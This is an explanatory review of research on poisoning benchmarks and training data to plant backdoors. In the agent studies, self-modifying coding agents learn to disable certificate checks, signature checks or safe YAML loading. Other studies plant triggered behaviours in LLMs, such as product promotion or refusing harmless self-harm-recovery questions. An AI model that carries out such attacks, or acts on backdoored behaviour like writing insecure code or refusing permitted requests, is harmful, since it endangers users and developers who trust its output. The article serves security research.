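Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in one system but not in two others. In the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, it looked for safe ways to handle the certificate errors. One run produced a tool that searches for trusted certificates, and the other produced a tool that can write code without the certificate check, but only on request. One of these agents passed one of the five poisoned tasks and the other passed two, and both wrote safe code for neutral tasks. In SICA and Hyperagents, the same model wrote and followed instructions to switch off the check, and passed all five poisoned tasks.

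This could be because an instruction is in the model's context whenever it applies, while a tool has no effect unless the model calls it, or because the three systems prompt for improvements differently. The experiments can't separate these explanations, since the systems differ in both respects.

Vulnerability also depends on the model. In the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen was vulnerable and gpt-oss-120b wasn't, although both produced insecure tools. A full comparison of the three models across the three systems wasn't possible because gpt-oss-120b couldn't complete SICA's self-improvement step, and neither it nor Qwen could produce working changes in Hyperagents. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, also failed there. A model too weak to improve the agent would also be of little use to an attacker.

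Other designs may behave differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-Agent, neither of which Roesner and Kohno tested. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a version by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task.

### Responses from the systems' developers

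All three systems are research projects, and as far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses them to write production code. They point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes much of the code for its own new versions, although people review that code. They didn't test Claude Code in this role, so the experiments don't show whether a poisoned benchmark could influence it.

They sent a draft of their paper to the developers of all three systems and encouraged them to warn users on their project pages. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the version-history leak described earlier and agreed with the proposed fix. A brief search found no published response to the poisoning attack itself and no attempt to replicate it. The search didn't cover the projects' code pages or peer-review sites, where a response could easily have appeared.

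A version of the Hyperagents paper dated November 2026 doesn't cite the attack. In its safety discussion, Zhang and colleagues say that they keep the final test tasks hidden from the agents, and acknowledge that agents can still game the tasks used during evolution. The certificate attack relies on the evolution tasks, so hiding the final test wouldn't prevent it. An unpoisoned final test might not reveal the damage either, because the poisoned agents' code works normally on sites with valid certificates.

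## What makes a benchmark exploitable

Roesner and Kohno started with five kinds of vulnerability. Three never reached a full run, and a fourth reached one but mostly failed. These failures help to show which benchmarks could change an agent and which would probably have no effect on it.

### Three tests before a full attack

A 15-round run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes roughly 1,000 calls to a language model. To avoid making that many calls for poor candidates, Roesner and Kohno used three smaller tests, which they call feasibility probes. They ran the probes on the version of the system with the changed diagnosis prompt.

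The baseline probe checks whether the starting agent writes the vulnerability in poisoned tasks but not in clean ones. An agent that also writes it in clean tasks is already insecure, so an attacker has nothing to add. In the proposal probe, the researchers run the diagnosis step 40 times on the log of the agent's attempts and count how often it proposes a tool that would write the insecure code. The implementation probe checks, for 24 such proposals, whether the agent builds the vulnerability into the tool, since models sometimes correct a flaw while building.

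Besides the disabled certificate check, the candidates were:

- a missing access check, which lets any user read restricted records
- code injection, where a program runs text from its input as code
- unchecked redirects, where a program compares the first web address with a list of permitted sites but ignores where that address leads
- a data-export backdoor, which returns every record when a request contains a certain keyword

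| Vulnerability | Model | In poisoned tasks | In clean tasks | In proposals | In finished tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | gpt-oss-120b | 10/10 | 6/10 | 0/40 | not tested |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 10/10 | 1/10 | 0/40 | not tested |
| Code injection | gpt-oss-120b | 10/10 | 0/10 | 1/40 | not tested |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 10/10 | 0/10 | 2/40 | not tested |
| Unchecked redirects | gpt-oss-120b | 6/10 | 0/10 | 0/40 | not tested |
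| | Qwen3.5-397B | 10/10 | 8/10 | 2/40 | not tested |
| Data-export backdoor | gpt-oss-120b | 10/10 | 0/10 | 7/40 | 5/24 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 10/10 | 0/10 | 9/40 | 6/24 |
| Disabled certificate check | gpt-oss-120b | 4/10 | 0/10 | 11/40 | 19/24 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 4/10 | 0/10 | 10/40 | 22/24 |

Most of the failures came at the proposal stage. Both models readily wrote insecure code in individual tasks but rarely recommended it as a tool for general use. For code injection, for example, gpt-oss-120b proposed a helper that would evaluate formulas safely. The baseline probe also ruled out two combinations because, in clean tasks, gpt-oss-120b often left out the access check and Qwen usually failed to check redirects.

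Of the four combinations of vulnerability and model that passed all three probes, only the certificate check with Qwen led to a reliable attack. The probes end once the tool exists, so they don't test whether the agent will use it, and gpt-oss-120b never used the insecure certificate tool it built. Some candidates that failed the probes might also have worked, but the researchers didn't try full attacks with them.

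*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write "skills", reusable instructions based on their past work. The attacker adds poisoned tasks to the ones the agent learns from. The attack succeeds only if the malicious rule gets into a skill, the agent loads that skill on a later task, the agent follows the rule, and following it has the effect the attacker wanted. In one failed attempt, the agent wrote the rule into a skill but never loaded that skill. In another, it loaded the skill but ignored the rule.

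Attackers benefit greatly from knowing where an attempt fails. Lin and colleagues had a language model revise the poisoned tasks using the results for each stage, and undid revisions that made the results worse. This method had an average attack success rate of 79.6%, compared with 27.8% for a simpler method that neither used the stage results nor undid revisions.

### Five properties that were enough

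Roesner and Kohno identify five properties that made the certificate attack possible. They claim that these properties were sufficient, but not that every attack needs all five. The properties were sufficient only with a susceptible model and scaffold, since the attack failed with some of the models and scaffolds they tried, even though the benchmark was the same.

**The tasks require or reward the flaw.** A self-modifying agent changes in response to its failures and scores on a benchmark. If a secure solution also passes, the agent is under little pressure to change. Secure solutions failed the certificate tasks, and the error messages pointed to the cause. Secure solutions passed in all three types that the probes eliminated, so those experiments don't show whether stronger pressure would have made the attacks work.

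**The flaw is invisible on ordinary tasks.** Code without the certificate check still works on ordinary sites, so an insecure version of the agent loses no points on honest tests that ignore security. Lin and colleagues tried both adding unwanted material to correct answers and making the answers wrong, which allows a rough comparison. On the same questions about tables, with the same model, the added material appeared 98.7% of the time in one framework and 69.0% in another. The attack that made answers wrong succeeded 80.0% and 34.0% of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the second measure counts only questions that the agent otherwise answered correctly.

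**The tasks give few cues.** If a task mentioned an internal test server, the agent might learn to switch off the check only on such servers. Without that detail, it is more likely to learn a rule for HTTPS in general. Other researchers have studied similar over-generalisation. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that learns from experience. The defence correctly blocks a real attack, draws too broad a rule from it, and then refuses legitimate actions. *SEABench* (2026) uses 48 sequences of tasks to test whether, without any attacker, habits that help an agent with harmless work become unsafe in other settings.

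**The vulnerability is a common coding pattern.** The attacker can't write the agent's code, so they have to rely on the model to produce the vulnerability. Switching off certificate checks takes a few lines of standard-library Python, which models have probably seen many times. The attack worked poorly with benchmarks that depended on more unusual code.

**The model is safe by default.** An agent that writes insecure code from the start already passes the poisoned tasks and has nothing to fix. This explains why the poisoned certificate tasks made the best attack even though the starting agent wrote the flaw in only 4 of the 10 during the probe, the lowest rate of any candidate. Roesner and Kohno originally looked for a high rate in the probe, but for later candidates they checked whether the starting agent failed some of the tasks.

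The last two properties conflict somewhat, because the model has to be good at writing the insecure code but avoid it by default. This probably rules out many vulnerabilities. It also means training models to write secure code by default may not protect self-modifying agents, because a safer default creates the initial failures that the attack needs.

### A backdoor that agents treated as a local convention

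The data-export backdoor passed the probes but failed in almost every full run, perhaps partly because each round was unlikely to produce an insecure tool. Multiplying the proposal rate by the implementation rate gives a 3.6% chance per round with gpt-oss-120b and 5.6% with Qwen, compared with 22% to 23% for certificates. If those rates held for 12 rounds, about 36% of gpt-oss-120b runs and 50% of Qwen runs would produce at least one insecure tool, and the agent would still have to use it.

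Roesner and Kohno tried two versions of the benchmark. In the optional version, the reference solution contained the backdoor but the tests ignored it. In the required version, an agent had to include the backdoor to pass. Only one of the nine evolutions they ran across the two versions produced an agent that wrote the backdoor in neutral tasks.

All four runs with the optional version scored 0/30 on neutral tasks. One run with gpt-oss-120b produced a tool that always added the backdoor, but the agent never used the tool. Qwen built tools that searched a project's existing code for the backdoor and copied it only if they found it. Qwen thus treated the backdoor as a convention of those projects, which was reasonable, since a programmer who joins a project and finds an unusual export feature will keep it there without adding it to all their later work.

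With the required version, Qwen wrote the backdoor in 12 of 30 neutral solutions in one run of the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and in none in the other run. Those 12 programs could return every record, including one marked secret, although the task asked for a single record. Most of the other 18 were too malformed to run, so the agent may have had a stronger tendency to write the backdoor than 12/30 suggests. But it had also become bad at writing working code, which a developer would probably notice first.

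The other three runs with the required version, on all three systems, produced no backdoor and scored zero on the benchmark. SICA and Hyperagents correctly identified the missing feature as the cause of their failures, but responded by trying to handle hidden requirements better in general. When every version scores zero, selection can't favour any of them. The certificate tasks didn't have this problem because the starting agent already passed some of them.

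Lin and colleagues had much more success with backdoors, but their poisoned tasks state the malicious rule openly, so a person reading the tasks could easily notice it. An attacker who wants a secret trigger might do better to poison training data, as Wu and colleagues did.

### Signature checks and file loading

Roesner and Kohno then gave their list of properties to Claude Code, which suggested more vulnerabilities and wrote candidate benchmarks under their direction. Two of the benchmarks worked at least partly.

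One vulnerability involves JSON Web Tokens, signed pieces of data that a server can use to identify a user. If the server doesn't check the signature, anyone can forge a token. The other involves YAML configuration files. Python has a safe way to load these files and an unsafe way that lets a malicious file run its own code. The table shows how often the evolved agents wrote these vulnerabilities in neutral tasks, which the starting agents never did.

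| System and model | Signature check off | Unsafe file loading |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified prompt), Qwen3.5-397B | 43/48 | 30/30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 15/48 | 9/30 (less dangerous option) |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 35/48 | 23/30 (less dangerous option) |

The file-loading results for SICA and Hyperagents are less serious than they look, because these agents chose a middle option that no longer lets a file run code directly, though it can still be dangerous in some programs. Certificate checking has no similar middle option, which may be why the attack that targeted it gave more uniform results.

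The signature results also show partial over-generalisation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool switched off the check for tasks with ordinary words such as "read" but kept it for tasks with words such as "verify". SICA passed only 60% of the poisoned signature tasks, so more rounds might have strengthened the effect. Each figure comes from a single run, which isn't enough to rank the three systems.

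The two new attacks are some evidence that the properties matter and that an attacker could use them to find further vulnerabilities fairly quickly. But Roesner and Kohno describe only the suggestions that worked, so it is hard to tell how much better the list is than trial and error.

### How an agent's design helps or hinders the attack

The wording of the improvement prompt seems to matter a lot, since the attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine needed a rewritten prompt. Zhang and colleagues regard that system's fixed, handcrafted diagnosis step as a limitation because it was specific to coding benchmarks, and in Hyperagents they replaced it with open-ended instructions so that the system could improve at other work. This may have removed an accidental defence, but the experiments also used different models, so the prompt may not be the whole explanation.

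None of the three systems' improvement instructions mention security. In SICA's Qwen runs, all three models that review proposed changes endorsed disabling certificate checks everywhere, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the part of the system that edits the agent described the new behaviour as a security problem and proposed a fix, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained.

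Self-modifying agents overfit even when nobody is attacking them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that evolved scaffolds did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than simple ways of using more compute on each task, and generalised poorly to held-out tasks. An agent that overfits may quickly learn the behaviour an attacker builds into a benchmark. However, the attacker also needs that behaviour to carry over to other work, and many benchmark-specific changes apparently don't.

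### Force against stealth

Roesner and Kohno first tried to hide the poison as well as possible by leaving it out of the scoring. They found that the most effective benchmarks could be passed only with code that contained the vulnerability. This makes the poison easier to notice, because a reviewer who tries to solve such a task securely will fail and may ask why. If the vulnerability is optional, a reviewer sees only some poor example code, but the scoring gives the agent little incentive to learn from it.

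Lin and colleagues also found little pressure to keep their malicious rule when they tried to add unwanted material to correct answers. SkillOpt, one of their frameworks, ranks proposed changes before accepting them, and early on it often dropped the rule because the rule did not affect whether answers were correct. The weak pressure made the attack harder but did not prevent it, and the final attack still succeeded 66.7% of the time on that dataset.

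The certificate benchmark partly avoids the conflict because its requirement has an innocent explanation, so a reviewer could notice that the tasks require switching off the certificate check and still approve them. The signature tasks are harder to excuse, since an honest test would normally supply tokens that pass the signature check. Developers should probably worry most about safeguards that programmers sometimes have good reason to disable.

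### A few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark

A small share of poisoned tasks can reverse a close ranking, as calculated earlier. But to change what an agent learns, its failures on those tasks have to stand out among all its other failures. Roesner and Kohno didn't test an attack with so small a share of poisoned tasks.

The closest measurements come from *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests an attack on SkillClaw, a system that writes shared skills from records of many users' sessions with an agent. The attacker contributes a few records that make a harmful practice look useful. The table shows how often the practice appeared in the resulting skill.

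| Attacker's records | All records | Attacker's share | Skills with the harmful practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5/25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21/25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25/25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22/25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0/5 |

The number of poisoned records seems to matter more than their share. Three in 100 worked far better than one in 30, although the shares are almost equal. This makes sense for a system that looks for recurring patterns, since it can treat a single case as noise. If the same held for benchmarks, a handful of poisoned tasks among hundreds might work.

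There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Chen and colleagues let the attacker write the records, whereas a benchmark's author can only set tasks and hope that the agent's own attempts show the right pattern. They also measured only the text of the skills, not what agents later did. *SkillPoison* (2026) measured how their attack and a similar one affected later tasks. With five poisoned records, the better of the two succeeded at most 14.66%, 29.40% and 7.14% of the time on three datasets. *SkillPoison* was comparing these attacks with its own method, which left little incentive to optimise them, but the gap between the two papers' results suggests that a rule written into a skill often has no effect.

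A self-modifying agent might also be tested on too few poisoned tasks for the attack to work. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tests each new version on ten tasks. If an attacker has poisoned 15 tasks in a benchmark of 500 and the system draws its ten at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned task is about 26%, and the chance of getting two or more is about 3%. Versions that do well attempt more tasks, which improves the attacker's odds.

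Selection would also help the attacker less. An insecure version that passes all 15 poisoned tasks gains at most three percentage points over a secure version. If the three best versions are all insecure and each has a three-point lead, then under the Hyperagents rule described earlier, with equal numbers of offspring, each would be only about 1.2 times as likely as the secure version to become a parent. In the earlier example, where the scores differed much more, the ratio was 49. Still, an insecure instruction that doesn't lower the score on the other 485 tasks could survive without any help from selection.

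Other experiments used too much poison to settle whether a diluted attack works. Lin and colleagues normally added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones, and found that the attack's success generally rose as they increased the number of poisoned tasks from 1 to 40. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), half of the records the agent learned from contained the trigger. A diluted attack seems more likely to work against a system that collects many records before looking for patterns than against one that examines a few failures at a time, but nobody has tested this directly.

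### What an attacker can find out in advance

An attacker can practise on a copy of a system if its developers have published the code, as they have for all three systems that Roesner and Kohno studied. The copy doesn't have to use the same model. Lin and colleagues developed poisoned tasks with one model and used them against another, with an average success rate of 84.6% (range 59.7% to 100%). Practising with the victim's own model gave about 82% in the same settings. Many of these results, each an average of three runs, are close to two thirds or 100%. This suggests that most individual runs either worked almost completely or failed, and that many of the differences between models result from a single run.

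Their attacker knew how the system evolved and had access to its ordinary learning tasks, but an outsider might lack this knowledge and access. The table separates what an attacker could learn from what would depend on the developer or chance.

| Factor | What the attacker must know | What a copy can show cheaply | What the attacker can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | That models know the insecure code but avoid it by default | Whether the starting agent fails some of the tasks | The habits of newer models |
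| Model | Roughly which models developers are likely to use | How several of them respond to the tasks | Which model the developer picks |
| Improvement prompt | How the system turns failures into changes | Whether the published prompt leads to an insecure proposal | Any changes the developer has made to the prompt |
| Later behaviour | Whether the system writes tools, instructions or skills | Very little, since this takes full runs | Whether the agent uses the tool or follows the instruction |
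| Other benchmarks | How diluted the poisoned tasks will be | The effect of a guessed mixture, at the cost of full runs | Which benchmarks the developer adds, and whether any of them test security |
| Review | Who or what checks the tasks and the changes | How a typical automated reviewer responds | What a human reviewer notices |

An attacker who publishes a benchmark for anyone to use doesn't need to know a particular victim's model, prompt and other tests. If 50 teams adopt the benchmark and one in ten has a susceptible combination of these, the attacker gets five poisoned agents.

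## Backdoors planted through data that raises benchmark scores

The attacks on self-modifying agents left the underlying model unchanged. To change the model's weights, an attacker has to get a developer to train on poisoned data, and few developers will train on a stranger's dataset unless it seems to improve their model. Two groups of researchers therefore built poisoned datasets that raise a model's benchmark scores while teaching it behavior the attacker wants.

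### A reasoning dataset with ten altered examples

Many developers train models on reasoning datasets, in which each question comes with a final answer and a long worked solution, called a reasoning trace. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six popular ones on Hugging Face, each downloaded between 2,000 and 76,000 times a month. A careful developer might check the final answers, but few people would read all the traces, which can run to thousands of words.

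The researchers took a dataset of 1,000 examples and worked the attacker's message into the solution traces for ten chemistry problems, leaving the questions and correct answers unchanged. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on the whole dataset and asked it 100 questions of a kind that didn't appear in the training data. For the programming test, they altered 200 of 20,000 examples.

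| What the attacker wanted | Altered examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a made-up chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 79% |
| Repeat a misconception about chemistry | Chemistry | 43% |
| Recommend one company's VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic | Chemistry | 69% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes people | Chemistry | 22% |
| Use an unverified library in code that collects data from websites | Other programming tasks | 98% |

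In these attacks, the topic of the question is the trigger. The model never recommended the textbook when the researchers asked about other subjects. Getting the model to mention a product was easier than getting it to state something false, perhaps because a false claim conflicts with what the model learned in its original training.

The model's benchmark scores also rose after the VPN advertising attack, from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 39.4% to 51.0% on the science questions in GPQA. On AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, its score rose from 20.0% to 33.3%, which means it solved four more problems. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the gains as 10–15% across all three benchmarks, but the model that overstated VPN anonymity gained only 6.1 points on GPQA.

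These gains are relative to the model before any training on reasoning data, so they don't show that the poison itself helped. When the researchers varied the share of altered examples from zero to 2%, the benchmark scores stayed about the same. A clean copy of the dataset would probably have been just as attractive to developers. Training on the poisoned dataset also lowered the scores of the versions of Qwen with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a developer who saw that would have no reason to keep it.

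Further training did little to remove the unwanted behaviour. Three more passes over clean reasoning data reduced the success rate of one attack from 81% to 80%. On a smaller model, further training on good and bad mathematical solutions reduced it from 60% to 51%, but the model's MATH-500 score fell from 63.8% to 51.2%.

### The two goals of BenchDoor

Wu and colleagues studied the same incentive more generally, and included attacks in which the benchmark itself carries the poison. They call their attacks BenchDoor. Let B be the benchmark's test set and T a separate set of inputs that contain the trigger, which the developer never sees. The two goals are:

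benchmark gain = Score(trained model, B) − Score(baseline model, B) > 0

attack success rate = share of inputs in T on which the trained model does what the attacker wants, which should be high

An ordinary backdoor attack only has to keep the model's normal performance about the same, but BenchDoor also has to improve the benchmark score, so that the developer has a reason to use the data. The definition sets no exact threshold for a "high" success rate and no minimum for the gain. A gain of a tenth of a point would count, though it would persuade few developers to use the data.

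### Five ways for the poison to reach the model

The five scenarios differ in what the attacker controls and what the developer trains on. In all of them, the developer measures the result on the benchmark's test set.

| Scenario | Attacker controls | Developer trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The benchmark's training split, or a separate dataset that promises a higher score | That training data |
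| Test items | The test set | The test items themselves |
| Rewritten test items | The test set | New examples that a language model writes from the test items |
| Rewritten and filtered items | The test set | The same kind of examples, without those that closely resemble a test item |
| Training and test data | Both | The training data only |

Thought-Transfer is an example of the first scenario, in which a developer can follow the textbook rules perfectly and still end up with a backdoor.

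In the last scenario, the developer again keeps the training and test data separate, but the attacker has prepared both. Wu and colleagues put the backdoor only in the training data but added a shortcut to both datasets. On two of their three tasks, the shortcut was a difference in the wording of the instructions that reveals the correct answer. A model that learns the shortcut gets a very high test score without being any better at the task, so the training data appears to the developer to have worked extremely well.

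### Three tasks and two small models

The researchers tested all five scenarios on three benchmarks. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from earlier sections, TweetEval tests whether a model can classify tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and FalseReject checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Benchmark | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Training examples | Poisoned examples |
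|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A change in the answer format | Choose the first option | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) |
| TweetEval | The text is about AI | Call it negative | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| FalseReject | Harmless questions about recovery from self-harm or about drug safety | Refuse to answer | 13,300 | 266 (2%) |

The FalseReject backdoor would probably do the most direct harm, because many of the people whose questions it blocks would be trying to keep themselves or someone else safe.

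In these experiments, the attacker poisons 250 of the 5,000 questions in the MMLU test set. The developer then repeats or rewrites each question up to four times to get a training set of about 20,000, so the attacker gets about 1,000 poisoned training items by writing only 250. The attacker also poisons 250 of the 2,500 items in the TweetEval test set.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, two small open models, for two passes over the data. The table gives the benchmark gain in percentage points and the attack success rate (ASR) after training.

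| Benchmark | Scenario | Qwen gain | Qwen ASR | Gemma gain | Gemma ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Training data | 2.3 | 95.8% | 3.6 | 100% |
| | Test items | 40.3 | 89.4% | 46.0 | 99.8% |
| | Rewritten items | 35.4 | 99.4% | 39.5 | 99.6% |
| | Rewritten and filtered | 34.8 | 99.4% | 39.5 | 99.0% |
| | Training and test data | 36.4 | 99.2% | 43.8 | 100% |
| TweetEval | Training data | 17.4 | 99.7% | 20.6 | 100% |
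| | Test items | 49.5 | 100% | 53.2 | 100% |
| | Rewritten items | 32.6 | 100% | 42.8 | 100% |
| | Rewritten and filtered | 30.0 | 100% | 42.1 | 100% |
| | Training and test data | 41.9 | 100% | 46.8 | 100% |
| FalseReject | Training data | 37.3 | 91.7% | 36.4 | 99.7% |
| | Test items | 22.1 | 87.3% | 19.4 | 99.7% |
| | Rewritten items | 20.2 | 94.3% | 19.2 | 100% |
| | Rewritten and filtered | 20.5 | 90.3% | 17.5 | 100% |
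| | Training and test data | 29.9 | 82.3% | 14.8 | 96.7% |

The score rose in all 30 configurations, and the attack success rate ranged from 82.33% to 100%. After rewriting, with or without filtering, the success rate was at least 90.33%. The backdoors clearly work, at least on small models that have just finished training, but the gains in score need more careful interpretation.

### Where the higher scores come from

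For MMLU and TweetEval, the baseline is the released model without extra training. For FalseReject, it is a model trained on the same number of examples, all general. Wu and colleagues don't compare their poisoned datasets with unpoisoned versions of them, so the gains measure the value of the whole dataset rather than that of the poison.

The poison seems to reduce the gain. When the researchers increased the share of poisoned training examples and tested Qwen on an unmodified benchmark, the gain fell on all three tasks. An honest supplier with the same clean data could therefore offer a dataset that produces a slightly better score. An attacker would have to compete with such suppliers, perhaps by putting more effort into the clean part of the dataset.

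In the first scenario, where the developer follows the rules and the benchmark is honest, the gains on MMLU are only 2.3 and 3.6 points. With 5,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions, or somewhat less because both models answer the same ones. Even the smaller gain is therefore probably real for that trained model. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, and a second training run with different random choices might have given a smaller gain or none.

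The much larger gains with poisoned test sets come mostly from training on the test items. Training Qwen directly on the MMLU test items raised its score from 58.7% to 99.0%, which should make anyone familiar with the benchmark suspicious of such a small model. A developer who trained on the test deliberately would know why the score was so high and might still be pleased with it.

The poisoned answers also count as correct in these test sets for MMLU and TweetEval. The baseline model loses points on the poisoned items because the answer key is wrong, and the trained model gains points there by following the backdoor. But this can explain only a small part of the gain. Poisoned items make up 5% of the MMLU test, so they can account for at most 5 points of a gain of 35 to 46. On TweetEval, they can account for at most 10 points of a gain of 30 to 53. On FalseReject, the poison tends to lower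 the score, because models score points by answering harmless requests and the backdoor makes the model refuse some of them.

A developer who trains on an unpoisoned test set would get a similar increase, so the gain is no reason to prefer the poisoned benchmark. Its author has to make the benchmark popular in some other way, and then wait for developers who want a high score on it. In the first and last scenarios, by contrast, the gain is the reason developers would choose the data. Nobody has measured how strongly it would attract them. Wu and colleagues note that developers may also consider the supplier's reputation, the cost and their organisation's rules.

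### Why rewriting didn't remove the backdoor

When a language model rewrites a test question, it changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning and general layout. A trigger based on meaning or layout can therefore survive, while one that depends on odd words or characters is likely to disappear. Wu and colleagues tested four triggers by having three commercial models rewrite the questions. Two triggers survived in almost every example, and the other two in almost none. Rewriting would therefore protect a developer from some attackers, but not from one who expected it.

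Rewriting sometimes made the attack stronger. With Qwen on MMLU, the attack succeeded 89.4% of the time when the developer repeated the original items and 99.4% when the developer trained on rewritten ones. The difference was larger with less poison. At a rate of 1%, where 50 poisoned questions became 200 training examples, the attack succeeded 56.2% of the time with exact repeats and more than 92% with rewritten versions. The model may learn a more general pattern from four versions of a question than from four copies. On TweetEval, rewriting gave no such advantage. Even with 2% poison, the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time with poisoned test items, whether or not the developer rewrote them.

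The backdoor's survival after filtering is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter evidently left most of the test material in place. It compared only sequences of words, and the gain on MMLU barely changed, falling from 35.4 to 34.8 points for Qwen and by less than 0.1 points for Gemma. The language-model judge described earlier might have removed most of the test material, including the poisoned examples, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

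### A weaker result with preference training

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in the dataset. Wu and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method in which the developer gives the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. In 10% of the pairs, the "better" answer expressed a negative view of AI that the user hadn't asked for.

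The attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark score rose by 1.0 points for Pythia and 18.3 points for Qwen. After training, Pythia assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, but the models seldom wrote such answers to new questions.

The researchers suggest that this is because DPO rewards a difference between the probabilities of two answers. If training makes the rejected answer a thousand times less likely, the model has learned the pair even if the attacker's answer is no more likely than before. Supervised fine-tuning directly increases the probability of the attacker's answer.

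However, the DPO test also used different models and a harder behaviour, which was volunteering a negative opinion in free text rather than choosing one of three labels. Supervised fine-tuning might have done worse on that behaviour too. Preference training isn't a reliable defence. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned preference data for 22 models and found that the effect grew with the share of poisoned data and that larger models weren't always more resistant.

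### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Several recent studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Poisoning rates of 2% to 10% may therefore be less impractical than they sound, even though a developer who mixes a poisoned dataset with other data will lower the rate. Wu and colleagues didn't test mixtures of benchmark test data with other training data.

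The best-known evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), mentioned earlier. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough for any size. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

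The number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an agent built on Qwen3-4B. The share of poisoned data again didn't matter, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more. With a different kind of trigger, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 91.4% from only 90 poisoned examples.

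When the training dataset is small, a handful of poisoned examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models mention a particular name, place, animal or year in their creative writing. They tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent link between size and vulnerability. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one point on average, so a developer who looked only at those scores would be unlikely to notice the attack.

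The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as the number. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (*Pick Your Poison*, 2026) kept the number fixed and found attack success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples they used. They also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, with two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. Randomly chosen pairs worked 16% of the time on average, and the best pair their method found worked 72% of the time.

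| Study | Clean data | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 9,000 to 19,000 examples | 266 to 1,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, chemistry traces | 990 examples | 10 | 22% to 79% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 10 | 38.8% on average, 91.5% at most |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 | 200 examples | 2 | 16% on average, 72% for the best pair found |
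| *SilentCall* | 795 to 3,181 examples | About 1,000 or more | Often at least 90% |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 250 | Worked on every model size |

The attacks that used very few examples depended on particular conditions. Finding the best pair for Kimi-K2.5 took 200 trial runs of fine-tuning and testing. In their main tests on Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues trained for 50 or 100 passes over the data, compared with two in BenchDoor. When they doubled the clean data, the attack stopped working under one training method, though under another it still reached 71% in some runs. An attacker who can't predict the developer's training settings would have a better chance with hundreds of examples.

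The number of different items in a poisoned test set may matter as well as the number of training examples made from them. In BenchDoor's TweetEval tests with Qwen, 100 different poisoned examples in a separate training set gave a success rate of at least 99%, but 50 poisoned test items, repeated or rewritten to make about 200 examples, gave less than 8%. Wu and colleagues think the smaller set covered too narrow a range of material.

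### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting a suspicious dataset with clean data of the same kind can make it more harmful. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that all contained the same person's name. Another copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction in reply to prompts with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the original name.

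They argue that if every training example contains the trigger, nothing in the data shows that the trigger matters, so the model also needs clean examples of the same task without it. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, but it still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

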